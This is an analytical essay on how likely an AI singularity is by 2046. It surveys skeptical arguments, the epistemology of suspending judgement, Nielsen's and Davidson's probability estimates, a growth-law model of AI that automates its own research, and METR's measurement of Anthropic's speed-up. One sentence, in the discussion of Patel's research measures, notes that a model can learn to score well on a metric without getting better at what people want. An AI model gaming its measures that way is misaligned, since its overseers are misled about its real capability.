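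They recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Some of the measures they propose, such as early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, would help in either future. They also favor competition and open models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to pursue both cautiously and be ready to change course.

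In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan correct a common misreading of their view by explaining that slow adoption protects jobs but doesn't prevent misuse, because a criminal can use a new model without first reorganizing a company. They still oppose heavy restrictions on releasing models. They estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would gain a few months at most unless governments made them much harsher. They would rather test the defenses of schools, hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for the materials of synthetic biology. They admit that governments have done little of this, partly because it requires many agencies and firms to work together, while a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies.

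This advice is sensible if each harm is small enough for society to recover from. If an intelligence explosion fitted years of advances into a few months, defenders might not have time to repair one weakness before the next attack. A delay of a few months would also matter much more than it does now.

### Quiggin on narrow progress and demand

The economist John Quiggin doubts that fast progress in computing will spread to everything else. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, mostly reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. In it he argued that progress outside computing had become very slow, even though people who spend their lives at computers feel that everything is changing fast. His copy of the book had taken six weeks to arrive by post from America, about as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship, while he could download shelves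 of other books in minutes. Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier and often traveled more slowly.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) accepts that AI progress is narrow. He says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics but can't edit his videos. He replies that AI research is one of the narrow things AI is getting good at, and that better AI research improves everything else. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also worked for images. Methods first tested on high-school mathematics now help with many other kinds of problem. GPT-6 is still narrow, but it is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything, and Patel expects automated research to make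 that much progress in a single year.

For this to work, AI needs a way to tell whether its research is succeeding. Patel suggests measures such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objects that choosing a good measure is most of the job, because a model can learn to score well without getting better at what people want. She also thinks the data needed to train for such measures is hard to make.

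Patel has some evidence on data. He paid for a study, carried out with a Princeton student, that examined the text collections and model designs researchers used between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in basic training than better designs did, and most of the gains in data came from filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers already do that work, so AI that can replace them could do it too. But the study covers only public collections and the first stage of training, so it offers little evidence about skills like video editing, for which companies may need examples and judgments from people who do the job. Wu's point about measures is harder to answer, and it has some tentative support because models became less efficient when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method.

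The economic argument in Quiggin's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) is about the elasticity of demand for computing, or how strongly purchases respond to price. Quiggin explains that if this elasticity is above one, computing takes a growing share of the economy as it gets cheaper, and if it is below one, its share shrinks. For example, if the price halves and the elasticity is 1.5, people buy about 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more in total. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 1.4 times as much and spend 29% less.

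In a November 2026 repost under the same title, Quiggin says that the elasticity has been so close to one for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. He sees two possible futures. In one, superintelligent agents arrive and AI takes over the economy. In the other, AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves many other fields largely as they are, investors lose most of the money they put into data centers, and construction stops. He finds the second "a bit more plausible" at the moment but adds that nobody can be sure.

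This is a serious objection to any forecast that depends on companies paying for ever more chips, but it is a weaker guide to what would happen after AI could do most jobs. The decades of steady demand were for computers that needed people to work with them. Companies could pay for a computer that replaces a worker out of that worker's wages as well as the technology budget. Quiggin allows for this in the first of his two futures. If the money runs out before AI reaches that point, the likely result is a delay, and a delay of several years could still leave time for a singularity by 2046.

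Quiggin's subtitle compares superhuman AI with fusion power, which always seems to be twenty years away because the predicted date keeps moving. Earlier predictions of AI did fail, but recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little, while the heads of AI companies had expected slightly too much.

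### Erdil's slower timeline

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects AI to automate all work eventually but doubts that it will do so in the next few years. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave a median estimate of about twenty years for the full automation of remote work, which he noted most people would consider aggressive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost everyone at almost everything within two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus thought it might take over a century.

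In April 2025, Erdil saw no trend that would lead to full automation in two or three years. The recent growth in METR's time horizons makes that claim harder to defend, but it is only partial evidence against it because the trend covers well-specified software tasks.

He also doubts that AI could cause an explosion by improving software alone. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company that added a million automated researchers but no more chips might mostly get a longer queue for experiments. The queue matters less if models get more out of each experiment, as they did in *TasteVal*, but how much less depends on whether they can keep finding better ideas at that rate.

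His other reason is Moravec's paradox, which says that things people find easy, such as seeing and moving around, are often harder for machines than things people find difficult, such as chess. Erdil expects this to cause a lot of trouble once companies try to build AI agents that can do whole jobs. Patel's example of a model that can do prize-winning mathematics but can't edit videos fits the paradox. But the paradox would delay an intelligence explosion only if AI research depended on skills that are hard for machines, and much of that research happens in text and code.

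By November 2026, Erdil, one of the better-known skeptics of fast timelines, had a median of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He therefore gives at least an even chance that AI will be able to do all human work by 2040, and presumably a higher one by the end of the two-decade window in 2046. Full automation is not the same as a singularity, since it could arrive over fourteen fairly orderly years. But Erdil also gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, so his chance of one by 2046 should be at least that high.

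### Williams on what skeptics can still claim

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) sympathizes with skeptics of the view that within a few years AI will automate AI research, become superintelligent and transform the world. But he thinks they should admit how much they have in common with the people who hold that view. Responsible skeptics, he says, accept that AI is improving fast and that machines could in principle do anything a brain can do.

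He begins with priors, or what someone should expect before looking at the specific evidence. Extraordinary things rarely happen, and a singularity would be the largest and fastest transformation in human history. Thorstad argues the same way. A small calculation shows how much the prior matters. Suppose someone starts with a 1% credence, or odds of 1 to 99, and then sees evidence that is 20 times more likely if a singularity is coming than if it isn't. Their odds become 20 to 99, a credence of about 17%. Someone who starts at 0.1% and sees the same evidence ends up at about 2%.

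Nobody can say which comparison should set the prior. A singularity looks very unlikely when compared with all the predictions that the world was about to change completely, but less so when compared with the few technologies that can do part of the work of inventing their successors. The prior should also be higher for the next twenty years than for the next few, the period Williams discusses.

Williams then argues that the best skeptical arguments are about the speed and scale of AI progress, not its direction. If these arguments are right, AI will improve itself more slowly than proponents expect, superintelligence will be patchier and less powerful, and society will change more gradually. Over twenty years, a disagreement about speed alone may matter little. If Patel expects superintelligence four years from now and it takes four times as long, it will still arrive within that period,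 around the end of 2042. A disagreement about scale matters more, because allowing extra time makes no difference if AI levels off before it can outpace human institutions.

He also says he knows of no conclusive argument for skepticism. Skeptics therefore have to allow that they might be wrong, and he thinks this possibility should strongly influence what societies decide to do.

The skeptical claims that have held up worst are those about what AI can't do. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that level in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. It is no longer reasonable to say that language models only repeat their training text, or that deep learning has hit a wall.

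These results do much less to weaken the arguments about diminishing returns, slow adoption and weak demand. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can help solve an extremely hard problem when a computer can check the answer. It doesn't show how much harder the next improvement to AI will be, how quickly a hospital will change its procedures, or how many chips customers will pay for. A skeptic could have predicted the proof years in advance and still expected slow change.

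## The view that judgement should be suspended

Neither trends in AI ability nor comparisons with electricity or drug research show how much harder each improvement to AI will be than the last. Many people who have heard both sides conclude that nobody knows whether a singularity will come by 2046, and they decline to predict either way. They often call themselves agnostic, a word Thomas Huxley introduced in 1869 to describe his position on spiritual matters (Ferrari and Incurvati, 2021). Agnosticism about a singularity can be reasonable, but the word covers several states of mind, and some are much easier to defend than others.

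### Four kinds of agnostic

Suppose four people say they are agnostic about a singularity by 2046. Carol has never thought about it. Dora has thought about it and puts the chance at 50%. Edwin thinks the evidence allows anything from 5% to 80% and won't pick a number in between. Frank thinks nobody could know such a thing in advance.

Carol has no opinion, which is not the same as suspending judgment. The philosopher Jane Friedman points out in *Suspended Judgment* (2013) that cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they hadn't suspended judgment. Even thinking about a question may not be enough. Friedman imagines two readers who wonder whether her mother once sat on the jury in a bank robbery trial. One realizes he has no evidence and suspends judgment. The other starts working it out, but the plumber arrives and he forgets about it.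 He has no belief either, but he hasn't suspended judgment. Friedman describes the agnostic's attitude as something like "committed indecision", and she allows that an agnostic can still favor one answer. A poll that counts Carol's "don't know" together with that of someone who has studied the arguments therefore combines having no opinion with suspending judgment.

Dora has quite a definite opinion, since she should be glad to pay $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if a singularity comes by 2046, assuming money still has value then. Some philosophers think suspending judgement is just having a credence somewhere between 0 and 1. Friedman rejected this in another 2013 paper, arguing that in some cases a person must have a credence of 0 but may still suspend judgement. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) replies that her argument mixes up two notions of rationality and two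 ways of lacking evidence.

Whoever is right about that, the evidence behind Dora's number also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. You have seen the first tossed a hundred times, and it landed heads about half the time. You know nothing about the second, which could be biased either way. You might give heads a 50% chance for both, but one more toss should hardly change your estimate for the first coin and could change it a lot for the second. We have no such record for singularities, so if Dora is reasonable, her 50% is like the estimate for the second coin, and one good study of automated research should be able to change it a lot.

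Edwin has an imprecise credence. The encyclopedia suggests thinking of this as a committee whose members each have an exact credence. Edwin believes only what all the members agree on, and each member updates on new evidence. Suppose he gets evidence that is three times as likely if a singularity is coming as if it isn't. The member at 5% rises to about 14%, and the one at 80% to about 92%. Edwin has learned something, although his range of credences is no narrower than before.

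The encyclopedia also describes a way to measure how much someone leaves open. Edwin's lowest credence that a singularity will come is 5%, and his lowest credence that it won't is 20%. Subtracting both from 100% gives 75%, the degree to which he thinks the evidence leaves the question open. Dora gives 50% to each side, so the same calculation gives zero for her.

### Why not just pick a number?

The philosopher James Joyce defends imprecise credences by arguing that an exact number is often more precise than the evidence supports. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* illustrates this with urns of marbles. If you know that half the marbles in an urn are black, the chance of drawing a black one is 50%. If you know nothing about the colors, you could put the chance at 50%, because the marble is either black or not, or at one in eleven, because English has eleven basic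 color words. Both answers treat the possibilities equally, and you have no reason to prefer one list of possibilities to the other.

The same problem arises with dates. Suppose Edwin knows only that a singularity is between 1 and 100 years away. If he treats every number of years as equally likely, the chance that it comes within 20 years is about 19%. But he could instead consider speed, the share of the distance from today to a singularity that researchers cover each year, which would be between 1% and 100%. If he treats every speed as equally likely, the chance is about 96%, since any speed above 5% is fast enough. The example adapts an argument by the philosopher Jake Chandler, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies to how long ice stays in clouds and how fast it falls. A person therefore can't be neutral about the date just by spreading credence evenly, because there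 is more than one way to do so.

A range of probabilities can be so wide that even strong evidence barely narrows it. One commenter on Nielsen's essay thought that the less you know, the wider your range should be, and proposed one for human-level AI that ran from one in a billion to a billionth short of certainty. If someone with that range sees evidence a thousand times more likely if human-level AI is coming than if it isn't, the bottom of the range rises to one in a million and the top moves even closer to certainty. The range still covers nearly every probability.

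Vallinder calls this problem belief inertia and argues that it is very general. If people must start with every credence their evidence allows, and they start with hardly any evidence, then for almost every question their range will stay as wide as it was, whatever they learn. They could watch a coin of unknown bias land heads a thousand times and still allow any chance of heads on the next toss, because some members of the committee started out too stubborn for a thousand heads to change their minds. Joyce accepts this result for the coin. Vallinder thinks the problem affects nearly everything we believe, and that people should solve it by choosing their starting range partly by judgment. That seems right, but it reduces Edwin's advantage over Dora, because he had to choose two numbers that the evidence didn't determine and she had to choose only one.

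Frank's position is different because it is a claim about the world, so he needs evidence for it. Another of Nielsen's commenters argued similarly that nobody can predict when a singularity will occur because intelligence is an emergent property. But the weather emerges from the motion of air and water, and forecasters can predict it a few days ahead. Vinge's "opaque wall" doesn't support Frank's position much either, since it hides what happens after a singularity, not when one begins.

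Even if Frank is right that nobody can predict the date, there may still be a sensible probability. No physicist can tell when a particular carbon-11 atom will decay, but the chance that it decays within the next 20 minutes is about one half. Physicists know this from measuring huge numbers of atoms, and nobody has comparable data on singularities. So Frank has a good reason to distrust exact figures, but not to think that every probability is as good as any other.

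### Nielsen's three steps

Intelligent people had told Michael Nielsen with complete certainty that the singularity was "tosh", and others had told him with similar certainty that it should be one of humanity's central concerns. He wrote *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* in 2011 to see whether anyone could justify being so sure. Besides his ranges for anybody reasonable, he gave a narrower set for people with moderate views:

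| Step | Reasonable | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within 100 years | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| Rapid self-improvement, given human-level AI | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| A transformed world, given rapid self-improvement | 20–90% | 30–80% |
| All three | 0.2–73% | 1–51% |

Nielsen thinks that going beyond these limits means claiming to know more about minds and machines than anyone does. To give human-level AI a 99% probability, for example, someone would have to rule out every unknown obstacle, including a collapse of civilization. He also mentions a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time, which is a reason to be wary of confident claims about minds.

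For the last step he raised the lower limit to 20%, although he could imagine why a skeptic would choose a fairly low probability. Superintelligent machines might take no interest in people, or they might make theoretical discoveries very quickly while civilization still had to wait for something else. The second possibility is close to the bottleneck arguments that Thorstad and Narayanan make now.

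One commenter on the "tosh" side worried that this method would lend respectability to any claim that nobody can check. The usual example is Bertrand Russell's teapot, which supposedly orbits in space where no telescope can see it. If the worry is right, a reasonable person who lacks evidence must give the teapot a 10% chance of existing. Nielsen, whose version of the teapot orbits Saturn, replied that we know a great deal about how it would have to get there. Only a few spacecraft have gone to Saturn. Engineers watch the weight of these craft closely, and would also have noticed a hidden teapot whenever a craft adjusted its course. So a person can be almost certain that there is no teapot, and can explain why. After this exchange, the commenter was a little less sure that the singularity was tosh.

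The reply works for teapots, but ignorance alone can't justify giving a claim a 10% probability. If eleven mutually exclusive stories about what will first transform the world each got 10% because nobody understood them well enough to rule them out, the total would be 110%. A claim needs something in its favor before the 10% minimum makes sense. Human-level AI had that even in 2011, since brains show that intelligence is physically possible and thousands of researchers were trying to build it. Rapid self-improvement had only Good's argument and some models, so the minimum is harder to justify for that step.

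### Splitting the steps

The commenter who objected that Nielsen's range depends on how he divides the event then gave a chain of eight or nine steps. Among other things, the right software must be invented, fast enough hardware must be built, somebody with access to both must have a reason to combine them, and the legal system must let the AI rewrite itself.

Nielsen answered that splitting a step can't change its probability if the estimates are consistent. In his example, a skeptic puts four extra steps between building a human-level AI and letting it run freely, and gives each a 50% chance. Multiplying the four gives one in sixteen, so the skeptic is claiming that if people build such a machine, there is almost a 94% chance that they will keep it locked up. Hardly any important technology has stayed locked up for long, so the four estimates can't all be right.

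The commenter then said that people had been making exactly this complaint about Nielsen's own estimates, since three modest-looking doubts can multiply into an absurd one just as four can. I think both are right. Nielsen's equation is correct, but ranges that each look reasonable can still combine into an unreasonable one, and the only check is to look at the product and ask whether anyone would believe it.

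A different commenter doubted that people's estimates follow the equation. People tend to avoid very small and very large numbers, so they might say one in ten when they should say one in a hundred, and each further step adds a similar error. This commenter would rather ask people directly for the chance of a singularity. But the direct answer can be badly wrong too, especially if the idea sounds like science fiction. It seems better to ask both ways. If somebody says 1% when asked directly but 50% for each of the three steps, which multiply to 12.5%, at least one of those estimates has to change.

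### Twenty years instead of a hundred

Nielsen's figures cover the century to 2111. If the annual chance is constant, 73% over the century is equivalent to about 23% over twenty years, and 0.2% to 0.04%.

Nielsen's lower limits don't carry over unchanged to a shorter period. If ignorance alone required us to give human-level AI at least a 10% chance in every year that it hadn't yet arrived, the chance over a century would be above 99.99%, far beyond his upper limit of 90%. Ruling out human-level AI for the next hundred years takes deep insight, much more than ruling it out for next year. Ruling it out for twenty years takes an amount somewhere in between, which his argument from ignorance doesn't specify.

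People know more about human-level AI than they did in 2011, and even Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If human-level AI by 2046 has a 50% probability and Nielsen's other two ranges are unchanged, the probability of a singularity by then is between 1% and about 40%. (This ignores the possibility that human-level AI arrives in 2045 and the remaining steps take until 2050.) The shorter period lowers the top of the range a good deal, but the bottom is higher than the 0.2% that Nielsen gave for the whole century. Almost all the remaining disagreement is about what happens after human-level AI, so the case for suspending judgement depends on that step rather than on whether machines can think.

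### Numbers from almost no evidence

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks what it would be reasonable to believe about human-level AI while knowing hardly anything about AI. He imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, usually taken as the start of the field. Once a year this person hears how much effort and computing power researchers have used and whether they have achieved human-level AI yet, but nothing else about what AI can do.

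The traditional tool for such problems is Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the daily chance of a sunrise was fixed but unknown, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

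Each year since 1956 counts as a failure for AI, which makes 70 so far. The chance of failing again next year is 71/72, then 72/73 the year after, and so on up to 90/91 in the twentieth year. Multiplying these fractions gives a 71/91 chance of failing in all twenty years, so the chance of success within twenty years is 20/91, or about 22%. Counting in months makes almost no difference, because 840 failed months give a 240/1,081 chance of success in the next 240 months, which is also about 22%.

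Davidson thinks this is too high because of where the rule starts. With no failures yet, Laplace's rule gives success in the first year a 50% chance, so in 1956 it would have given human-level AI even odds of arriving within a year. (The monthly version is sillier still, as it gives even odds for the first month.) He keeps the same kind of calculation but lets people choose a lower chance for the first year. If that chance is 1 in 300, then after 70 failures the chance for the next year is 1 in 370, and the chance for the next twenty years is 20/389, or about 5%. Other starting points give other answers:

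| Chance given to the first year | Chance of human-level AI in the next 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 22% |
| 1 in 50 | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% |
| 1 in 300 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.6% |

Davidson chose his starting points by comparing human-level AI with things such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favored figures between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and thought anything outside 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50 would be hard to justify. He admits that these choices are highly subjective. In a discussion of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's model, one commenter called the approach useless, because AI research has no clear "first trial" that could have a sensible probability. Davidson defends the model as a way of writing down how much effort someone thinks AI might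 take, which doesn't require believing that each year is literally a draw from a lottery. For example, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 means even odds that AI takes about 300 years or less.

Calendar years are also a poor measure of effort, since many more people work on AI now than in 1960, and they have far more computing power. When Davidson counted researchers' working years instead, his central estimate for human-level AI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%, and when he counted growth in computing power, it rose to 15%. Combining the methods and allowing that human-level AI may be impossible, he arrived at about 8%, though he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

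Davidson's event is the development of a program, or several programs, that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human for no more money. This is only the first of Nielsen's steps, so none of these numbers is the probability of a singularity. Multiplying by Nielsen's probability ranges for the other two steps reduces 5% to between 0.1% and 4%, and 22% to between 0.4% and 18%.

They also leave out nearly all the evidence. The person in isolation hasn't heard about METR's time horizons or the Riemann hypothesis, but somebody who has read the news and still quotes the 5% is disregarding most of what they know. Suppose the isolated person is let out and decides that everything they now see is 20 times as likely if human-level AI is coming by 2046 as if it isn't. Their 5% becomes 51%. Someone could argue for a factor of 5, which gives 21%, or for 100, which gives 84%.

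The calculation does show that seventy years of failure proves little. To put the chance of human-level AI in the next twenty years below 2%, someone must start with a first-year chance of less than about 1 in 900, which means thinking in 1956 that it was as likely as not to take nine centuries or more. Few people who say "they've been promising this since the fifties" hold such an extreme view.

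### "Nobody knows" does not mean "not soon"

If nobody knows when a singularity will come, then nobody can be sure that it will come after 2046 or that it will come in 2029. People who say the date is unknown often still act as if it were a long way off, which doesn't follow.

One of Nielsen's commenters objected that it was "extremely premature" to put any probability on the singularity. Nielsen replied that people who dismiss it as nonsense have already given it a very low probability. Plans also imply a probability. Suppose the trustees of a pension fund assume that the economy of 2046 will work much like today's. They may say they have no view on AI, but their plan makes sense only if the chance of a singularity by then is small enough to ignore. To defend that assumption, they need the arguments of a skeptic like Thorstad, and even Williams, who sympathizes with the skeptics, knows of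 none that is conclusive.

Edwin's credence ranges from 5% to 80%. Philosophers disagree about how someone with such a range should act, but the range excludes zero, so he would be mistaken to treat zero as his cautious default. He might reasonably decide to do nothing about a singularity because he has no useful way to prepare for one, or because other problems are more pressing. Those are reasons about what he can do, and he would need to defend them as such, because "nobody knows" doesn't support them.

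### When agnosticism is an evasion

Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, argues that people who suspend judgment always have at least a mild interest in the answer. The question is on their list of things to find out, but they needn't be working on it, since a person can be curious about something for a lifetime and never look it up. Someone who loses all interest in the answer is no longer suspending judgment and simply has no opinion.

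The philosopher Matthew McGrath disagrees. He imagines someone who must judge whether an employee should lose their job, and who expects better evidence next week. This person is afraid of jumping to a conclusion before then, so they somehow make themselves stop being curious. McGrath thinks they are still suspending judgment. Friedman thinks they aren't if their interest has really gone, and that people who want to avoid a question should hope to drop it completely. It is hard to say who is right about such an odd case, and Friedman doubts that intuition can decide it.

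Friedman's account helps to distinguish agnosticism from evasion. Consider a minister who says that nobody can know whether a singularity is coming, can't name any finding that would change that view, and has asked no one to look for one. Friedman might say that the minister isn't suspending judgment. A dentist could give the same answer without evading anything, because none of the dentist's decisions this year depend on whether a singularity is coming. But the minister may have to decide whether to fund tests of automated research or make companies report on it, and refusing to think about the question won't postpone those decisions.

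Agnosticism is also an evasion when people apply it to only one side, for example by demanding proof from a forecaster who says 2030 but not from one who says 2100. Uncertainty about the whole question also doesn't justify avoiding the parts that people can investigate. Perhaps nobody knows whether superintelligence would transform the world, but METR has tried to measure whether AI now speeds up AI research, and others could try to measure it better.

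An agnostic can meet most of these complaints by saying in advance what evidence would change their view. Edwin might say that he will lower the top of his range if AI companies automate more and more of their research for three years and progress gets no faster. He might add that he will raise the bottom if a company builds two generations of AI in a row with no human researchers, and the second takes half as long as the first.

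## Whether AI research can speed itself up without stalling

Even if AI matches human researchers before 2046, a singularity may not follow, because each improvement to AI may be harder to find than the last. In the equation economists use for this problem, the outcome depends mostly on the returns to research, or r. Estimates of r are too imprecise to show whether fully automated AI research would speed up or slow down.

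### How the loop works

Suppose a company has an AI that does AI research as well as its best staff. The company runs many copies of it to look for better training methods, better data, and code that gets more out of the same chips. The company then uses their findings to upgrade the copies, and this larger or more skilled workforce looks for the next improvement.

Better chips would help too, but they take years to design and manufacture, while a company can use better software almost immediately. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore focus on software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) and treat the supply of chips as roughly fixed. Their group includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

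The automated workforce could be very large from the start. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a day. In one test, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task with an eight-hour limit, the length of a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be about ten times too high or too low. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

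No company has fully automated AI research yet. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

### The growth law

Let A be the quality of the AI software. Its percentage growth rate rises with research effort and falls as the easy ideas run out. The number b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth rate that a team of fixed size can produce. The number λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate.

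Once AI does all the research, effort no longer depends on hiring people. It rises in step with A, because software that runs twice as efficiently lets the company run twice as many copies on the same chips. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, thanks to the larger workforce, and divides it by 2^b, because ideas are scarcer. If e stands for λ − b, the growth law is

dA/dt = cA^(1+e)

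where dA/dt is the speed at which A increases and c is a constant that fits the equation to the present pace. The returns to research, r, are λ divided by b, so e is also equal to b(r − 1).

If r is above 1, e is positive and each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, progress continues but each doubling takes longer. (In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + e, so the two sets of figures are not interchangeable.)

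### Why the equation reaches infinity

Chan and colleagues use central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for b. These give an r of 1.386 and an e of 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% (2^−0.39) as long as the one before. The times add up to a finite total, as in Chalmers's example, where each doubling took half as long. The equation therefore has a blow-up date, at which A becomes infinite.

The time left until that date is 1/(e × g), where g is the present growth rate. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency, counting only gains from better software, so g is ln 2 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.154 a month. With e at 0.39, the blow-up comes after 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 16.7 months.

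The pace doubles by the halfway point, a little over eight months in. It reaches ten times today's pace after 15 months, when A is about 370 times its starting value and doubles every two weeks. (Chan and colleagues put the tenfold pace at 17 months because they count in whole doublings and assume the first one takes the full 4.5 months.) A month and a half later, A would be doubling in less than a day and a half.

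No company could keep up that pace with present methods, since training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies can improve a model repeatedly after its main training, and more efficient methods could shorten training. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and chip speed is limited.

Ord shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, the time needed to go around the loop once, falls toward zero. If it can't fall below a month and each generation is ten times better than the last, A grows at most a trillionfold in a year, which is still finite. Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any finite date, for example if A's rate of improvement is proportional to A times its logarithm.

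So the 16.7 months are an upper limit on how long the equation can describe any real company, not a forecast of when a singularity will happen. By then, waiting times, a shortage of chips or some physical limit must have slowed progress. Whether there is a singularity depends on how far A gets before that happens. The 16.7 months also start only when AI does all the research, which could be next year, decades from now or never.

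### How well anyone knows r

The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's study of three subfields of AI research, in which the central values of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The ranges with a 90% chance of containing the true value are much wider. Chan and colleagues give them as 0.727 to 2.094 for the first subfield, about 0.38 to 2.71 for the second, and about 1.07 to 3.21 for the third. Two of the three ranges include values below 1, at which the loop would slow down.

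The growth law turns these values into times. The table keeps b at 1.01 and starts from a growth rate that would double A in 4.5 months:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | 21% longer | about 11 years |
| 1 | the same | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.386 | 24% shorter | about 15½ months |
| 2.094 | 54% shorter | about 6 months |

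The first of the three ranges therefore allows anything from six months to eleven years for the same amount of progress.

The value of 1.40 for λ also looks too high. It means twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and can't divide every job between them. The companies' computing power was growing fast during the years the data cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the estimate of r too high. If λ were 1 and b stayed the same, r would be 0.99 and the loop wouldn't accelerate. The answer could therefore easily change, though 0.99 isn't a better estimate of r, because fitting the data again with a lower λ would probably change b too.

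Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out the improvements companies make to a model after its basic training and the tools they build around it. They also treat a more capable AI as if it were more researchers, although a crowd of mediocre researchers may never find what one brilliant researcher would. Some errors could go either way. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. They measured software quality by the efficiency of training, but how many copies a company can run depends on how efficiently the trained model runs.

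Even if r is below 1, progress could be very fast for a while. Suppose r is 0.727, but automation makes research ten times faster at the start because millions of AI copies join a few thousand human researchers. Each doubling then takes 21% longer than the last, and the pace falls back to today's after about 12 doublings. Those 12 doublings take about 21 months, compared with four and a half years at today's pace, and make the software about 4,000 times better. Institutions might be unable to keep up, even though progress would be slowing throughout. It is also possible that r starts above 1 and falls below it after a few doublings, since there must be some limit to what software can achieve on a given set of chips.

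### Experiments, data and slow tasks

The growth law leaves out the computing power researchers need to test their ideas, and this need is why Erdil doubts that software alone could drive an explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't remove this obstacle, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Small tests can miss what happens at a large scale, but researchers already extrapolate from very small models to large ones, and automated researchers might learn to do it better.

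Data could also run short, because internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies get around this by letting models practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research has some of the same advantage, because an AI can change a program and soon see whether it runs better. Biology mostly lacks this advantage, so AI research that speeds itself up could improve AI's software skills much faster than its other abilities.

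Thorstad's argument that a process can't go faster than its slowest part applies to whatever AI can't automate. In a mathematical model that Chan and colleagues cite, growth still explodes if automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

Chan and colleagues conclude that a coherent path to an explosion fits the existing evidence. This is a modest claim, since the evidence also fits a path on which the loop slows down.

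### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI could already be speeding up research while people still do part of it, and METR looked for signs of this at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

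METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

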